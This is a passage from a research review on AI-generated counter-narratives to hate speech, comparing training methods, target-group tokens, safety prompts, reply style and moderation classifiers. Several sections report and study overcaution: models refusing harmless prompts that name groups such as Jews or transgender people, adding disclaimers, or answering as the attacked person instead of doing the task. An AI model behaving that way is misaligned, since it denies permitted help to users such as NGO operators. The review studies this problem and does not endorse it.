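The share for all the marked words together is λ, which was 0.4 in the final experiments. In a context of 20 words, three of them marked, each marked word should get 0.133 and each of the others 0.035. The loss for word i is:

Loss(i) = E(i) + α × (1 / |L|) × Σ KL(a(i, l) ‖ t(i))

E(i) is the prediction error for word i, a(i, l) is the list of actual attention weights in layer l, and t(i) is the list of target weights. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of a × log(a / t) over all the words in the context. It is zero when the two lists match and grows as they differ more. The sum in the loss covers all the layers, |L| is the number of layers, and α was 0.1.

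EAR treats every word alike, while KLAR is based on the assumption that identity and prejudice terms deserve extra attention. In the welfare example, KLAR put more of the attention on words such as "destroy", "welfare" and "citizen". If both methods make replies more specific, too much attention to relevant words in general can't be the whole problem. The problem might instead be too much attention to the group's name and too little to the accusation.

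### More specific but more repetitive replies

Bonaldi and colleagues tested both methods on familiar groups and in a repeat of the leave-one-target-out test with the same five groups. They generated the replies with beam search and contrastive search, a decoding method that avoids words too similar to the text so far. This time, seven trained annotators rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the average specificity.

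| Training method | Familiar groups, contrastive search | Absent groups, contrastive search | Familiar groups, beam search | Absent groups, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.62 | 2.18 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| EAR | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| KLAR | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.52 | 2.13 |

Without regularisation, specificity was 0.44 to 0.50 points lower for groups absent from the training data. Suitableness changed much less, from 3.46 for familiar groups to 3.45 for absent ones with contrastive search, and from 3.68 to 3.52 with beam search. The counter-narratives for absent groups were about as polite and acceptable, but they responded less to the particular accusation.

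These ratings are better evidence than the overlap scores of 2022 because people judged the replies directly. But the familiar and absent conditions used different messages, which could account for some of the gap. The familiar set included attacks on disabled people and people of colour, and its mix of groups followed the dataset, so Muslims had the largest share. The published ratings for absent groups are also averages over all five groups, so they could hide a much larger loss for one group than for another.

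Regularisation closed only part of the gap. EAR closed 37% of it with beam search and 18% with contrastive search, while KLAR closed 6% and 16%. The best score for groups absent from the training data, 2.29, was below the worst score for groups in it, 2.45. With contrastive search, both methods made replies about the groups in the training data less specific, which is hard to explain if uneven attention is the main cause of vague replies. Bonaldi and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings, and the smallest gains could easily be due to chance.

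The modest gains came with more repetition. For groups absent from training, the repetition rate with contrastive search rose from 13.5 to 14.1 under both KLAR and EAR. With beam search, it rose from 20.0 to 21.4 under KLAR and 22.2 under EAR. The largest increase was for familiar groups, from 16.6 to 21.5 under KLAR with beam search. The reference replies used to choose the settings had a rate of only 3.9.

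The example replies help explain how a model can become both more specific and more repetitive. EAR's answer to the message about citizenship and welfare cites the European Convention on Human Rights and its protection of private and family life. This is more informative than a line about people wanting a better life, but it doesn't address the claim and could be used to answer many other attacks on migrants. An operator might be satisfied with one such draft but would see the same treaty cited repeatedly when reading 50 of them.

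A model that attends more to an accusation doesn't necessarily produce a good argument against it. In response to a message that migrants steal jobs, the model trained with KLAR wrote that some of them do, and its only objection was that this didn't mean they were stealing "our culture".

### Target-group tokens

Newer work tells the model which group a hateful message targets. In *Beyond Generic Responses*, Chang, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) add target-group tokens to a model's vocabulary. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word, that the model represents as a list of numbers. Each target-group token stands for a group, such as migrants. During fine-tuning, developers pair each hateful message with the token for the group it targets, so the model learns to associate that token with replies about the group. Users then include the token when they want a reply.

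TUM NLP's *Target-Aware Counter-Speech Generation* is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on CONAN data. It has a token for each of the seven named groups in MultiTarget-CONAN and an eighth for "other".

Chang and colleagues found that the tokens made replies markedly more relevant to their context, particularly in small and medium models. Larger models that follow instructions, such as Meta's LLaMA-3, also benefited. The replies were evaluated with automatic measures and JudgeLM, a language model trained to judge other models' answers. Such a judge may rate a reply as more relevant because it names the right group, even if the argument is no better.

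This finding seems to conflict with the theory about attention. If models already give too much weight to the group's name, a further signal about the group should make replies more generic. Both could be true if the token identifies the group, so that the model can give more weight to the rest of the message. Tokens would also help when a message refers to a group only as "them". Comparing attention in models with and without tokens would show whether tokens shift it to the rest of the message.

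Tokens are unlikely to help groups that have no training examples, because a new token gains a useful meaning only through fine-tuning. A user who wants to answer hate against Roma would have to choose "other", which covers a mixture of groups, or borrow the token for migrants. The migrant token could produce arguments about asylum and border policy, which don't fit people whose families have lived in Europe for centuries.

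A model can write weaker replies even for a group it was trained on when the hate comes from a new source. TUM NLP tested its model on two sets of messages from CONAN and on sexist posts from a separate dataset, EDOS. An automatic score for whether the output is a valid counter-narrative was 0.946 and 0.888 on the CONAN sets and 0.857 on the sexist posts. Similarity between the reply and its context fell from about 0.78 to 0.69. The model had a token for women and had learned from replies defending them, so the lower scores can't be due to a missing group. A leave-one-target-out test can't detect this problem if all its messages come from the same dataset. TUM NLP gives no results for the same model without tokens, so we can't tell how much the tokens helped.

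A prompt can name a group without a special token. If an operator writes that a message attacks Roma, the model can use whatever it learned about Roma in pretraining. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* tests prompts with information that doesn't depend on the group. They can include the kind of trait that the message attributes to the group, such as being a moral and criminal threat, and whether the claim covers the whole group or most of it. An accusation of theft gets the same trait label whether it is about Roma or migrants. Such labels might help a model reuse a good argument when a message attacks a group that was not in its fine-tuning data.

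### Whether prompted chat models show the gap

The leave-one-target-out test doesn't apply directly to prompted chat models, because there are no training pairs to remove a group from. For the same reason, these models can't overfit to the frequent words in a few thousand pairs, which is the explanation Bonaldi and colleagues proposed for GPT-2's results.

LLaMA-3 improved when given target-group tokens, which suggests that larger models don't always make full use of the information in a message about its target. But LLaMA-3 dates from 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable. The researchers also measured the improvement on groups for which they had tokens and examples, so it doesn't show how the model handles a group without any.

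Tests of prompted models on MultiTarget-CONAN, like those in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, also can't show how models handle groups they were not trained on. They cover the same seven groups, all of which probably appear often in chat models' pretraining data. An informative test would have to include groups that are also rare in that data.

For a prompted chat model, the nearest equivalent to leaving a group out of the training data is to change the examples in the prompt. Researchers could give the model the same hateful messages with example replies about the attacked group, with examples about other groups, and with no examples. If raters found the replies less specific when the examples were about other groups than when they were about the attacked group, tools like Schmidt and Koch's browser extension would have a problem with groups missing from their example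 collection. If replies were just as specific without any examples, the simplest fix would be to leave out unsuitable examples.

The gap is probably smaller in current chat models than in GPT-2, because they depend much less on example replies. But swapping examples wouldn't show whether a model has enough information about a group like Roma to answer a false claim about them. Testing that would require real posts about Roma and raters who can tell which of the model's factual claims are true.

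## How safety training and default style affect replies

A chat model may know enough about a group to answer an attack on it and still write a poor reply. One possible reason is that its guardrails (the training, system prompts and filters meant to stop it from producing harmful text) can react to the hate speech the user has quoted. Another is its default style, which tends to be long, formal and upbeat unless the user asks for something else. Researchers have tested both on counter-narratives, but they have compared target groups only on other tasks.

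### How a guardrail can misfire

Suppose an NGO operator pastes in a post claiming that Roma steal children and asks for a reply. If the model reacts to the wording of the post and overlooks what the operator wants, it may refuse, write a reply with disclaimers that the operator then has to delete, or denounce the post as harmful without explaining why the accusation is false.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces unnecessary refusals to safety training, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns which wording goes with a refusal, but some of that wording is harmless, so it later refuses harmless requests that contain it. In an example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), someone asked Llama 2 how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a running program, and the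 model replied that it couldn't help anyone harm a living being.

If many of the harmful requests in safety training mention Jews or transgender people, the names of those groups could become triggers too. This is an inference from the general mechanism.

Filters that check a model's output can also flag acceptable replies. Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, ran a hate speech classifier on counter-narratives from three models. It flagged 5.6% of the replies that Cohere's Command R7B, given a plain prompt, wrote to messages from MultiTarget-CONAN. Some of the flagged replies were inappropriate, but many had only repeated part of the hateful message to refute it. A filter based on such a classifier would block some replies that address the accusation directly, while letting vaguer ones through.

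### Weaker arguments under a safety prompt

Guardrails can also affect the replies that a model does write. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024), in *Is Safer Better?*, tested this on 227 messages from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They wanted a model without safety training so that they could add and remove a guardrail, and chose the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct, which gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 unsafe requests. The second version did so for only 20, which suggested that its developer had added some safety training.

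The model received the same requests with and without Mistral's own safety prompt, which tells it to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content" and to promote "fairness and positivity". Each request asked for no more than two sentences.

The safety prompt made the replies less cogent and hardly any safer. Seventeen graduate-level volunteers scored a sample of the replies from 1 to 5, producing 285 sets of ratings. Average cogency was 3.04 with the prompt and 3.38 without it (p = 0.017), while suitableness and informativeness barely differed. An automatic safety score, on which 1 is safest, was 0.989 with the prompt and 0.985 without it.

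A safety prompt may have little left to improve. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) compared 360 generated replies with 360 from CONAN and MultiTarget-CONAN and found that classifiers for harmful language scored the two sets about equally.

One Stormfront post said that no amount of money or aid would bring "these people" into the civilised world. With the safety prompt, Mistral called the statement unethical and dehumanising, warned that it led to violence, and urged readers to create a more just society. Without the prompt, it wrote that scientific evidence doesn't support the idea that Black people are uncivilised, and that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation. The second reply at least disputes the claim, though neither mentions aid.

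The size of the effect depended on the request. When the request was only for counterspeech, cogency was 2.78 with the safety prompt and 3.53 without it. When the request also specified a part of the message to attack, such as the weakest claim or the implied statement, the gap was only about 0.2. A guardrail may therefore reduce cogency only slightly when operators tell the model what to argue against. But each combination of request and condition had only about 36 ratings, so this pattern is tentative.

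The main result isn't overwhelming either. The volunteers rated four qualities, and a standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. But Bonaldi and colleagues had named cogency in advance as the quality most likely to decline, which is a reason not to apply the correction.

A larger problem is that a system prompt differs from safety training. This prompt also includes an instruction to be positive, which may explain Mistral's calls for a just society better than caution does. A safety prompt without that instruction might do less damage. Stock phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is crucial to" were also common without the prompt. Replies written with it contained 58.6% of these phrases, compared with 50% if they had been evenly split.

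The experiment can't show whether guardrails harm replies about some groups more than others, because Bonaldi and colleagues don't report ratings by group. About 60% of the messages attacked ethnic groups, while only 4.8% (about 11 messages) concerned sexual orientation and 2.2% (about five) concerned gender. With so few messages, separate ratings for gay people or women would have meant little.

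### Selective refusal of requests for hate speech

Better evidence about groups comes from requests that a model should refuse. In selective refusal, a model refuses a request about one group but answers the same request about another. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 harmful requests from an existing collection and wrote a version of each for 41 groups, producing 32,800 prompts. One request was for a blog post suggesting that a group is unworthy of education and healthcare. They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and sorted the answers into full refusals, partial refusals (the model complied but added a disclaimer or an ethical warning) and compliance.

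| Type of group | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender women and men, except in GPT-4o | Men and women |
| Nationality | Mexicans, among the top three in every model | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual people |

Refusal rates differed significantly between groups for every combination of model and type of group except GPT-4o and gender (p = 0.087). The differences also appeared for people who belong to two groups. When Khorramrouz and Levy combined a transgender identity with a nationality or religion for which models seldom refused requests, the refusal rate was often much higher than for that nationality or religion alone.

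The figures for full refusals are the most reliable. Khorramrouz and Levy used keywords and the models themselves to label the answers, then checked 500 of the labels against those of two human annotators. On a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the labels reached 98% for full refusals but only about 55% for partial refusals and for compliance. They also ran each prompt only once and did not include disabled people among the 41 groups.

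Models should refuse these requests, so the guardrails here gave the least protection to men, Americans, Taoists and other groups about whom the models were more willing to write abuse. For counter-narratives, the groups better protected from abuse could instead be the ones at a disadvantage.

### Refusal of harmless text that names a group

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on harmless as well as harmful prompts and had language models classify the answers. How often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (−0.03). On one benchmark, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8%, though each complied with less than 0.5% of the harmful ones. A developer can therefore avoid many unnecessary refusals without making a model less safe.

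The rate of unnecessary refusals varied with the group mentioned. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jews and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% across all the groups in the same benchmark. When one writer simply stated that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B answered that it couldn't provide a response that people might perceive as discriminatory. The mention of Judaism was probably enough to trigger the refusal, since the writer hadn't asked for anything.

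A request for a counter-narrative is friendly to the group, like the harmless statement, but it also quotes an attack, like the harmful requests.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. The clearest support comes from Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, which produced harmful text for 9.0% of the hateful prompts about mental disability and for 2.6% to 5.7% of those about other groups. DeepSeek-R1 7B showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 0.05% for prompts about mental disability and 0.59% for those about Jews. Most of the other models had rates below 1% for every group.

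Differences that small may depend on which language model classified the answers. The two models' classifications had a correlation of 0.99 for refusals of harmless prompts but only 0.36 for harmful compliance, and one model found ten times as much harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B as the other. The results on refusals are therefore much more reliable than those on harmful compliance.

### Refusing to write hate and refusing to answer it

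A request to write hate and a request to answer it can contain the same group name and the same accusation. Refusing to write hate prevents harm, but a model that also refuses to answer it leaves the group without a defence. If a model often refuses to write abuse about transgender people, it may be good at recognising abuse, or it may only be reacting to the word "transgender". In the second case, users could find it hardest to get counter-narratives for the same groups that models most often refuse to write hate about.

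The direct evidence suggests refusals of this kind are rare. Ngueajio and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R7B to reply to all 5,003 messages in MultiTarget-CONAN and to 2,000 real tweets attacking women and immigrants. GPT-4o mini and Llama never refused. Command R7B answered everything in MultiTarget-CONAN and refused 0.9% of the tweets, or about 18, when given a plain prompt. Ngueajio and colleagues identified refusals by searching for common refusal phrases, so they may have missed some with unusual wording.

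The few refusals followed a pattern, with Command R7B especially sensitive to sexist slurs such as "bitch" and "whore". Sometimes, instead of refusing, it answered as though it were the person under attack, which the user hadn't asked for. Both failures would mostly affect women, because women are the main targets of these slurs. Eighteen tweets are too few to show how large the effect is, but they show how a model's reaction to particular words can lead it to treat groups differently.

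Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that quoting offensive text can trigger refusals even when the task is harmless. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, they gave 16 small and medium-sized open models three classification tasks. On average, the models refused 1.4% of prompts about whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% of those about politeness and 14.7% of those about offensiveness.

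That study was mainly about persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. The average refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one, a little over 8% for Muslim and transgender ones, and just over 4% for a man or an able-bodied person. The high rate for a white persona suggests that any mention of race could set off a refusal. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of the offensiveness prompts with personas and almost none without them.

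This matters because people who answer hate speech are sometimes victims of it themselves (*Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, 2024). A Muslim user might tell a model to write as a Muslim. If the results carry over to counter-narratives, that user would get more refusals than someone who gave no identity. A job-based persona may have the opposite effect. When Ngueajio and colleagues told Command R7B to act as an NGO worker, the share of tweets it refused fell from 0.9% to 0.05%.

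To connect the two kinds of refusal, researchers would have to test the same models with the same groups and accusations. They could start from counterfactual pairs, which are messages that differ only in the group named, and make three requests about each group:

- a request to write a post making the accusation
- a request for a counter-narrative to a post making the accusation
- a harmless request that names the group without the accusation, such as one for a short history of it.

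If the group's name triggers refusals, the same groups should have high refusal rates for all three requests. If the combination of name and accusation triggers them, refusals should be common for the first two requests but not the third. A model that recognises the user's purpose should refuse only the first. The accusations would have to be plausible for every group. This rules out many of the most common stereotypes, because few people would believe, for example, that Taoists control the banks.

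Counting refusals wouldn't be enough, because they are rare. To distinguish reliably between a refusal rate of 0.5% for one group and 1% for another, a test would need roughly 4,700 messages about each group. Raters should also look for disclaimers and for replies that only denounce the message, which may be more common than refusals.

The test should also use current models, because refusal rates can change a great deal between versions. The three models that Khorramrouz and Levy tested came out in 2024, and the newest models in the 2026 audit are from around the beginning of 2025. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates fell from 87% in Llama 2 13B to 0.1% in Llama 3.2 3B, and they also fell in Qwen models. But Gemma 2 models refused more often than the first Gemma models. Current chat models probably refuse few requests for counter-narratives, but the remaining refusals may not be evenly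 spread.

### Length, reading level and tone

A model that doesn't refuse may still write in a style that suits few situations. The replies in MultiTarget-CONAN average 25 words. The table shows the average length of the replies that Ngueajio and colleagues got from language models for the same messages.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Command R7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 72 words | 52 words | 65 words |
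| Acting as an NGO worker | 89 words | 106 words | 93 words |
| Acting as a compassionate NGO worker | 101 words | 122 words | 98 words |

They also measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which converts the length of sentences and words into a US school grade:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The replies in the dataset scored 8.7 for reading level, or about age 14. The models' replies typically required a college reading level. Two invented sentences show the difference. "Migrants pay taxes and work in our hospitals" scores about 5. "It is essential to recognise the important contributions of immigrant communities" scores about 15, although it contains less information.

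The readability formula is crude because it treats familiar long words like "community" as difficult. It also doesn't account for the reply's total length. The compassionate replies were the longest but also the easiest to read, so asking for shorter replies won't necessarily make them simpler.

Ngueajio and colleagues describe the dataset's replies as professionally written, but most of them are GPT-2 drafts that reviewers edited. The study therefore mostly compares edited replies from an old model with unedited replies from newer ones. This comparison still supports their point that people should check models' drafts.

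The newer models were also more positive. One classifier rated 96% of GPT-4o mini's plain replies to MultiTarget-CONAN as positive, compared with 33% of the dataset's own replies. A second classifier rated far fewer as positive, 37% of the model's replies and 7% of the dataset's. Ngueajio and colleagues read replies labelled as expressing admiration and found that they often put the discussion in a positive light instead of refuting the message.

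*Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's replies with those of ordinary Twitter users. The researchers collected 853 offensive comments on news stories, each with a reply from another user, and had GPT-4 answer the same comments without further instructions. Crowdworkers then labelled the main strategy of each reply.

| Strategy | Twitter users | GPT-4 |
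|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| Facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Denouncing | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Warning of consequences | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Counter-question | 8.9% | 3.3% |

Hostile replies don't count as counter-narratives here. Without them, positive tone still accounts for more of GPT-4's replies (21.7%) than of the users' (15.4%). GPT-4's replies were also more than twice as long on average (46.1 against 19.4). The crowdworkers often disagreed about strategies (agreement was 0.35 out of a possible 1), so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

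The drop in counter-questions fits Ngueajio and colleagues' finding that curiosity was among the most common emotions in the dataset's replies but not in the models' replies. A question such as "Where did you read that?" is short, needs no facts and makes the hateful speaker defend the claim. Models rarely write one unless the user asks for one.

The friendly style may make replies more convincing. When Lin and colleagues asked evaluators to imagine that they had sent the offensive comment, 77.4% said the model's reply would convince them more than the human one. But people who imagine having written such a comment may react more reasonably than people who actually wrote one.

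Human replies aren't always better than model-written ones. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) found that ordinary users' replies were more specific than the models' but sometimes less polite. Paid crowdworkers, however, often used the same template to call the language they were answering unacceptable.

### Whom the default style serves poorly

A reply written at a college reading level excludes some of the people it is meant to help. Ngueajio and colleagues warn that such replies can exclude marginalised groups, who may benefit most from accessible counter-narratives. A migrant who is still learning the language may understand an insult but not the reply written in their defence. Teenagers and bystanders with little schooling may have the same problem.

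The upbeat tone is a poor fit for other situations. Someone who reads that their community steals children needs the claim refuted, which a call to celebrate diversity doesn't do. After a threat, the same call can seem to play down the danger. Mathew and colleagues found anecdotal evidence of objections to friendly comments on hateful YouTube videos. Several replies said that friendliness wouldn't change the minds of hateful speakers.

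A friendly, positive reply can work well if it also contains an argument. In *Echoes of Norms*, bystanders found replies that appealed to reason more effective than replies that appealed to emotion, especially when the reasoning came with a positive tone. Shallow reasoning made the bot less persuasive. In Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity's Persian dataset, raters scored GPT-4o and Claude close behind human writers on how appropriate their tone was.

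AI help may also make people's replies sound less like their own. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 550 people to answer vaccine-sceptical posts with or without AI help. On a seven-point scale, those with help rated their replies as more effective (about 6.1 against 5.7) but less authentic in tone (about 5.8 against 6.3). Willingness to post did not differ significantly between the groups. The posts weren't hate speech, but the loss of authenticity could matter more to people defending their own group, because their experience is part of the argument.

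None of these studies compares reading level or tone by target group. Giving every group the same wordy, cheerful replies is a bias only if those replies work worse for some groups, for example because they face more threats or because more of their members have trouble reading the language. That is plausible but unmeasured. Comparing the two sets of messages that Ngueajio and colleagues used wouldn't show whether it is true, because the tweets about women and immigrants were also more explicit than the messages in MultiTarget-CONAN.

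Users can change much of the default style through the prompt. An NGO persona alone makes replies longer (see the table of reply lengths). Martone and colleagues combined one with written guidelines and a request for two sentences, which solved the length problem, but operators still had to cut stock phrases. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strategy and several human-written examples. Its replies became more varied, but a classifier scored them lower as counterspeech (0.61 instead of 0.79). The classifier may give conventional replies higher scores, so people would have to judge whether the new ones were worse.

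Giving the model more information doesn't reliably improve its replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* tested 36 set-ups of Llama 2 13B, an older model. Replies seemed more persuasive when the model was given the preceding conversation and some of the hateful user's earlier posts, but several other ways of tailoring replies made them worse.

In the browser extension by Schmidt and Koch, users can ask for a placeholder in each suggestion to fill with their own words. They can add a personal experience or a local fact that the model doesn't know, and members of the targeted group can decide how much about themselves to include in the reply.

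## Why implied and uncommon forms of hate get weaker replies

Shortening a reply or adding a personal detail helps only if the model has understood the attack. That is easy when a post states its accusation openly, but harder when it hints at the accusation, uses a code word or attacks someone for two identities at once. The one direct comparison found only a small difference in quality between replies to stated and implied stereotypes. The bigger problem is probably that hate speech detection software misses much of the implied kind, so those posts get no reply.

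### What a good reply has to do

The examples in this table are invented.

| Type | Example | What the reply has to do |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "Refugees commit most of the crime in this city." | Give the correct figure or explain the error |
| Implied stereotype | "Lock up your bikes, the caravans are back." | Identify the unspoken accusation that Roma steal, then dispute it |
| Coded term | A banker's name in triple brackets, which antisemites use to mark someone as Jewish | Explain the code, then answer the insinuation |
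| Attack on two identities | "Roma women only have babies for the benefits." | Answer the racism and the sexism together |

A model mainly needs the right fact to answer the claim about refugees. Before it can answer the remark about caravans, it has to work out who is under attack and what the accusation is. If it guesses wrong, accurate facts won't help. Spelling out the accusation can also introduce the stereotype to readers who had missed the hint.

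*Counter with Evidence!* sorts hate speech by the kind of answer it calls for. Its dataset, FactualCS, divides 4,784 messages into five categories:

- Misinformation makes a specific false claim, such as that immigrants raise crime rates. The reply should cite data.
- Conspiracy theories allege a secret plot, such as Jewish control of the world's banks. Believers often dismiss contrary evidence as part of the cover-up, so the reply should also expose how such stories work.
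- Stereotypes generalise about a group, for example by claiming that women can't handle leadership. The reply should offer facts and counterexamples.
- Dehumanising language compares people to animals, parasites or objects. The reply should appeal to moral, legal and social norms.
- Non-factual hate expresses disgust without making a claim. The reply should use empathy and social norms.

The mix of categories differs a lot between groups, as these shares of each group's messages show.

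| Group attacked | Misinformation | Conspiracy | Stereotype | Dehumanising | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants (837) | 33% | 2% | 33% | 12% | 20% |
| Women (644) | 2% | 0% | 28% | 26% | 44% |
| Muslims (583) | 17% | 4% | 46% | 15% | 17% |
| People of colour (481) | 4% | 1% | 48% | 36% | 11% |
| Jews (443) | 8% | 22% | 38% | 25% | 8% |
| LGBT+ people (400) | 9% | 1% | 29% | 28% | 34% |
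| Disabled people (120) | 1% | 0% | 34% | 61% | 4% |

A model that was good at correcting false claims and bad at everything else would therefore answer hate against migrants much better than hate against disabled people, even if the target group itself had no effect on its replies. The shares depend on the four collections that supplied the messages, so they don't describe hate speech in general. They also depend on how annotators labelled messages that fit more than one category. If a message compared people to animals and made a false claim about them, annotators normally labelled it as dehumanising.

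### Why typical messages teach the easiest replies

Most of the hateful messages that researchers use to train and test models state their accusation openly. In the English messages that *Deconstructing Stereotypes* reuses, explicit hate is about ten times as common as implicit hate. A model fine-tuned on such messages can do fairly well by reusing most of a message's words to deny it, as it could with "All Muslims are terrorists". Implicit hate only hints at its accusation, so it gives the model no such sentence to deny.

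Researchers often filter out difficult messages. FactualCS includes only messages of at least five words that clearly express a harmful intent. For the Stormfront experiment on guardrails, Bonaldi and colleagues discarded posts whose target was hard to identify. They also gave the model a tidied version of each argument instead of the original post, which even annotators sometimes found hard to follow. These choices make experiments easier to control, but they exclude many of the messages that would show whether a model can interpret implied hate.

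A few such messages remained. In 15 of the 227 Stormfront posts, annotators found no premise or conclusion that was hateful by itself. In one post, the hostility depends on who "they" refers to. The post complains that an Irish prison is like a luxury hotel for "them", if they get caught at all, and concludes that crime pays in Ireland.

Researchers test chat models on many of the same openly hateful messages, so a high average score is weak evidence that the models handle coded hate well.

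### Posts that no classifier flags

NGO operators can find hateful posts by reading. An automatic tool needs a classifier to find them first, and only then can a model write a reply. For such a tool:

Share of hateful posts answered well = share flagged × share of flagged posts answered well

*Watching the Watchers*, a 2024 audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, tested four commercial moderation services on four datasets. Half of the texts in each dataset were hateful or otherwise toxic. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists of machine-written texts designed to be subtle, while the other three contain more open abuse. The table shows the share of toxic texts that each service missed.

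| Service | ToxiGen | MegaSpeech | Jigsaw | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52.0% | 43.9% | 8.1% | 20.0% |
| Google | 35.5% | 12.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 64.0% | 41.9% | 28.1% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 56.0% | 37.3% | 25.6% | 8.9% |

Every service did worst on ToxiGen. Google missed the least there, but it also flagged 39.1% of the harmless texts, compared with 7.2% for Amazon. (The published figure for OpenAI is 33.2%, which doesn't fit its other scores and is probably a misprint for 3.32%.)

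Suppose Amazon's classifier flags posts and a model replies well to 90% of those it flags, whatever their type. Then 83% of the toxic texts in the Jigsaw dataset would get a good reply, but only 43% of those in ToxiGen. The real gap may be smaller, because Amazon may have trained its classifier on Jigsaw, as Hartmann and colleagues suspect. The datasets also differ in ways other than how openly they express hostility.

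All the services also tended to flag too much text about LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, while most were unreliable at detecting hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer swapped terms for majority and minority groups in otherwise identical sentences to isolate the effect of a group's name. They used 25,738 sentence pairs built from templates and 9,190 from MegaSpeech. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the toxicity score in every service and every sample. Most effects were fairly small, and bias concerning women had largely disappeared.

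*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit, used five million queries to test five moderation services. The services missed implied hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, but wrongly flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and ordinary content about the same people, partly because they often relied on identity terms such as "black". An implied attack can leave its target unnamed, but a reply defending the group usually names it. A platform using such a service could therefore leave the attack up and hide the reply.

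Both audits predate today's leading models, which may recognise implied hate better. Developers who use a newer model as the classifier would have to measure separately how many hateful posts it misses, because a test of finished replies excludes posts that never received a reply.

### Writing out the unspoken accusation

Once a tool has found a post, a model can try to write out what the post implies before anyone chooses a reply. Akazawa, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Distilling Implied Bias from Hate Speech for Counter Narrative Selection*, trained three kinds of model on 30,585 examples to do this. They found that using the implied statements to pick replies from MultiTarget-CONAN worked better than the standard approach without them.

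The models often failed on sarcasm and on posts that didn't name their target. When one post attacked gay people without using the word "gay", the best model identified the target as women and produced the statement "women are HIV". It had generated the target before the statement, so the wrong target led to a wrong statement. Target identification was least accurate for migrants and disabled people. Only 3.1% of the examples were about disabled people, which Akazawa and colleagues give as a likely reason.

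These models were small by current standards, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. But a newer model could still make the same kind of error and write a fluent reply that defends the wrong group.

### Six ways to answer a stereotype

A model that has identified the stereotype still needs an argument against it. Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, compared six strategies drawn from psychology and philosophy. Against the stereotype that women are shallow, a reply could:

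- point to another group with the same trait (many men are shallow too)
- describe other qualities of the group (many women are intelligent and profound)
- give counterexamples, such as women philosophers and scientists
- explain where the stereotype came from, such as a history of sexism
- broaden the point to everyone (people in every group have all sorts of personalities)
- denounce the statement as a hurtful generalisation.

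Crowdworkers chose the two most convincing replies to each of ten stereotypes about ten groups. They picked broadening most often as their first choice and denouncing least often. When first and second choices were combined, they picked describing other qualities most often. Preferences also depended on the stereotype. For example, nobody chose broadening for the stereotype about feminists.

Mun and colleagues then studied a Reddit forum where users mark comments that changed their minds. They compared those comments with replies that GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller model, wrote to the same kind of post. Counterexamples appeared in 43.6% of the persuasive human comments, 31.5% of GPT-4's replies and 11.4% of Alpaca's. GPT-4 denounced the post in 55.6% of its replies, compared with 32.6% of the human comments and 32.3% of Alpaca's replies.

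The finding about counterexamples is firmer than the one about denouncing. GPT-4 also labelled the strategies, and the researchers checked its labels against 200 comments and replies that they had labelled themselves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 for counterexamples but only 0.46 for denouncing, where answering "no" every time would have scored 0.44. Lin and colleagues had crowdworkers label the main strategy of each reply, and by those labels GPT-4 denounced only slightly more often than Twitter users did.

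The same weakness affects the most relevant result about target groups, that GPT-4 denounced the message more often when a stereotype concerned race, appearance or religion. If that is right, people attacked on those grounds were more often defended with the strategy that crowdworkers found least convincing. But the posts about each group also differed, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

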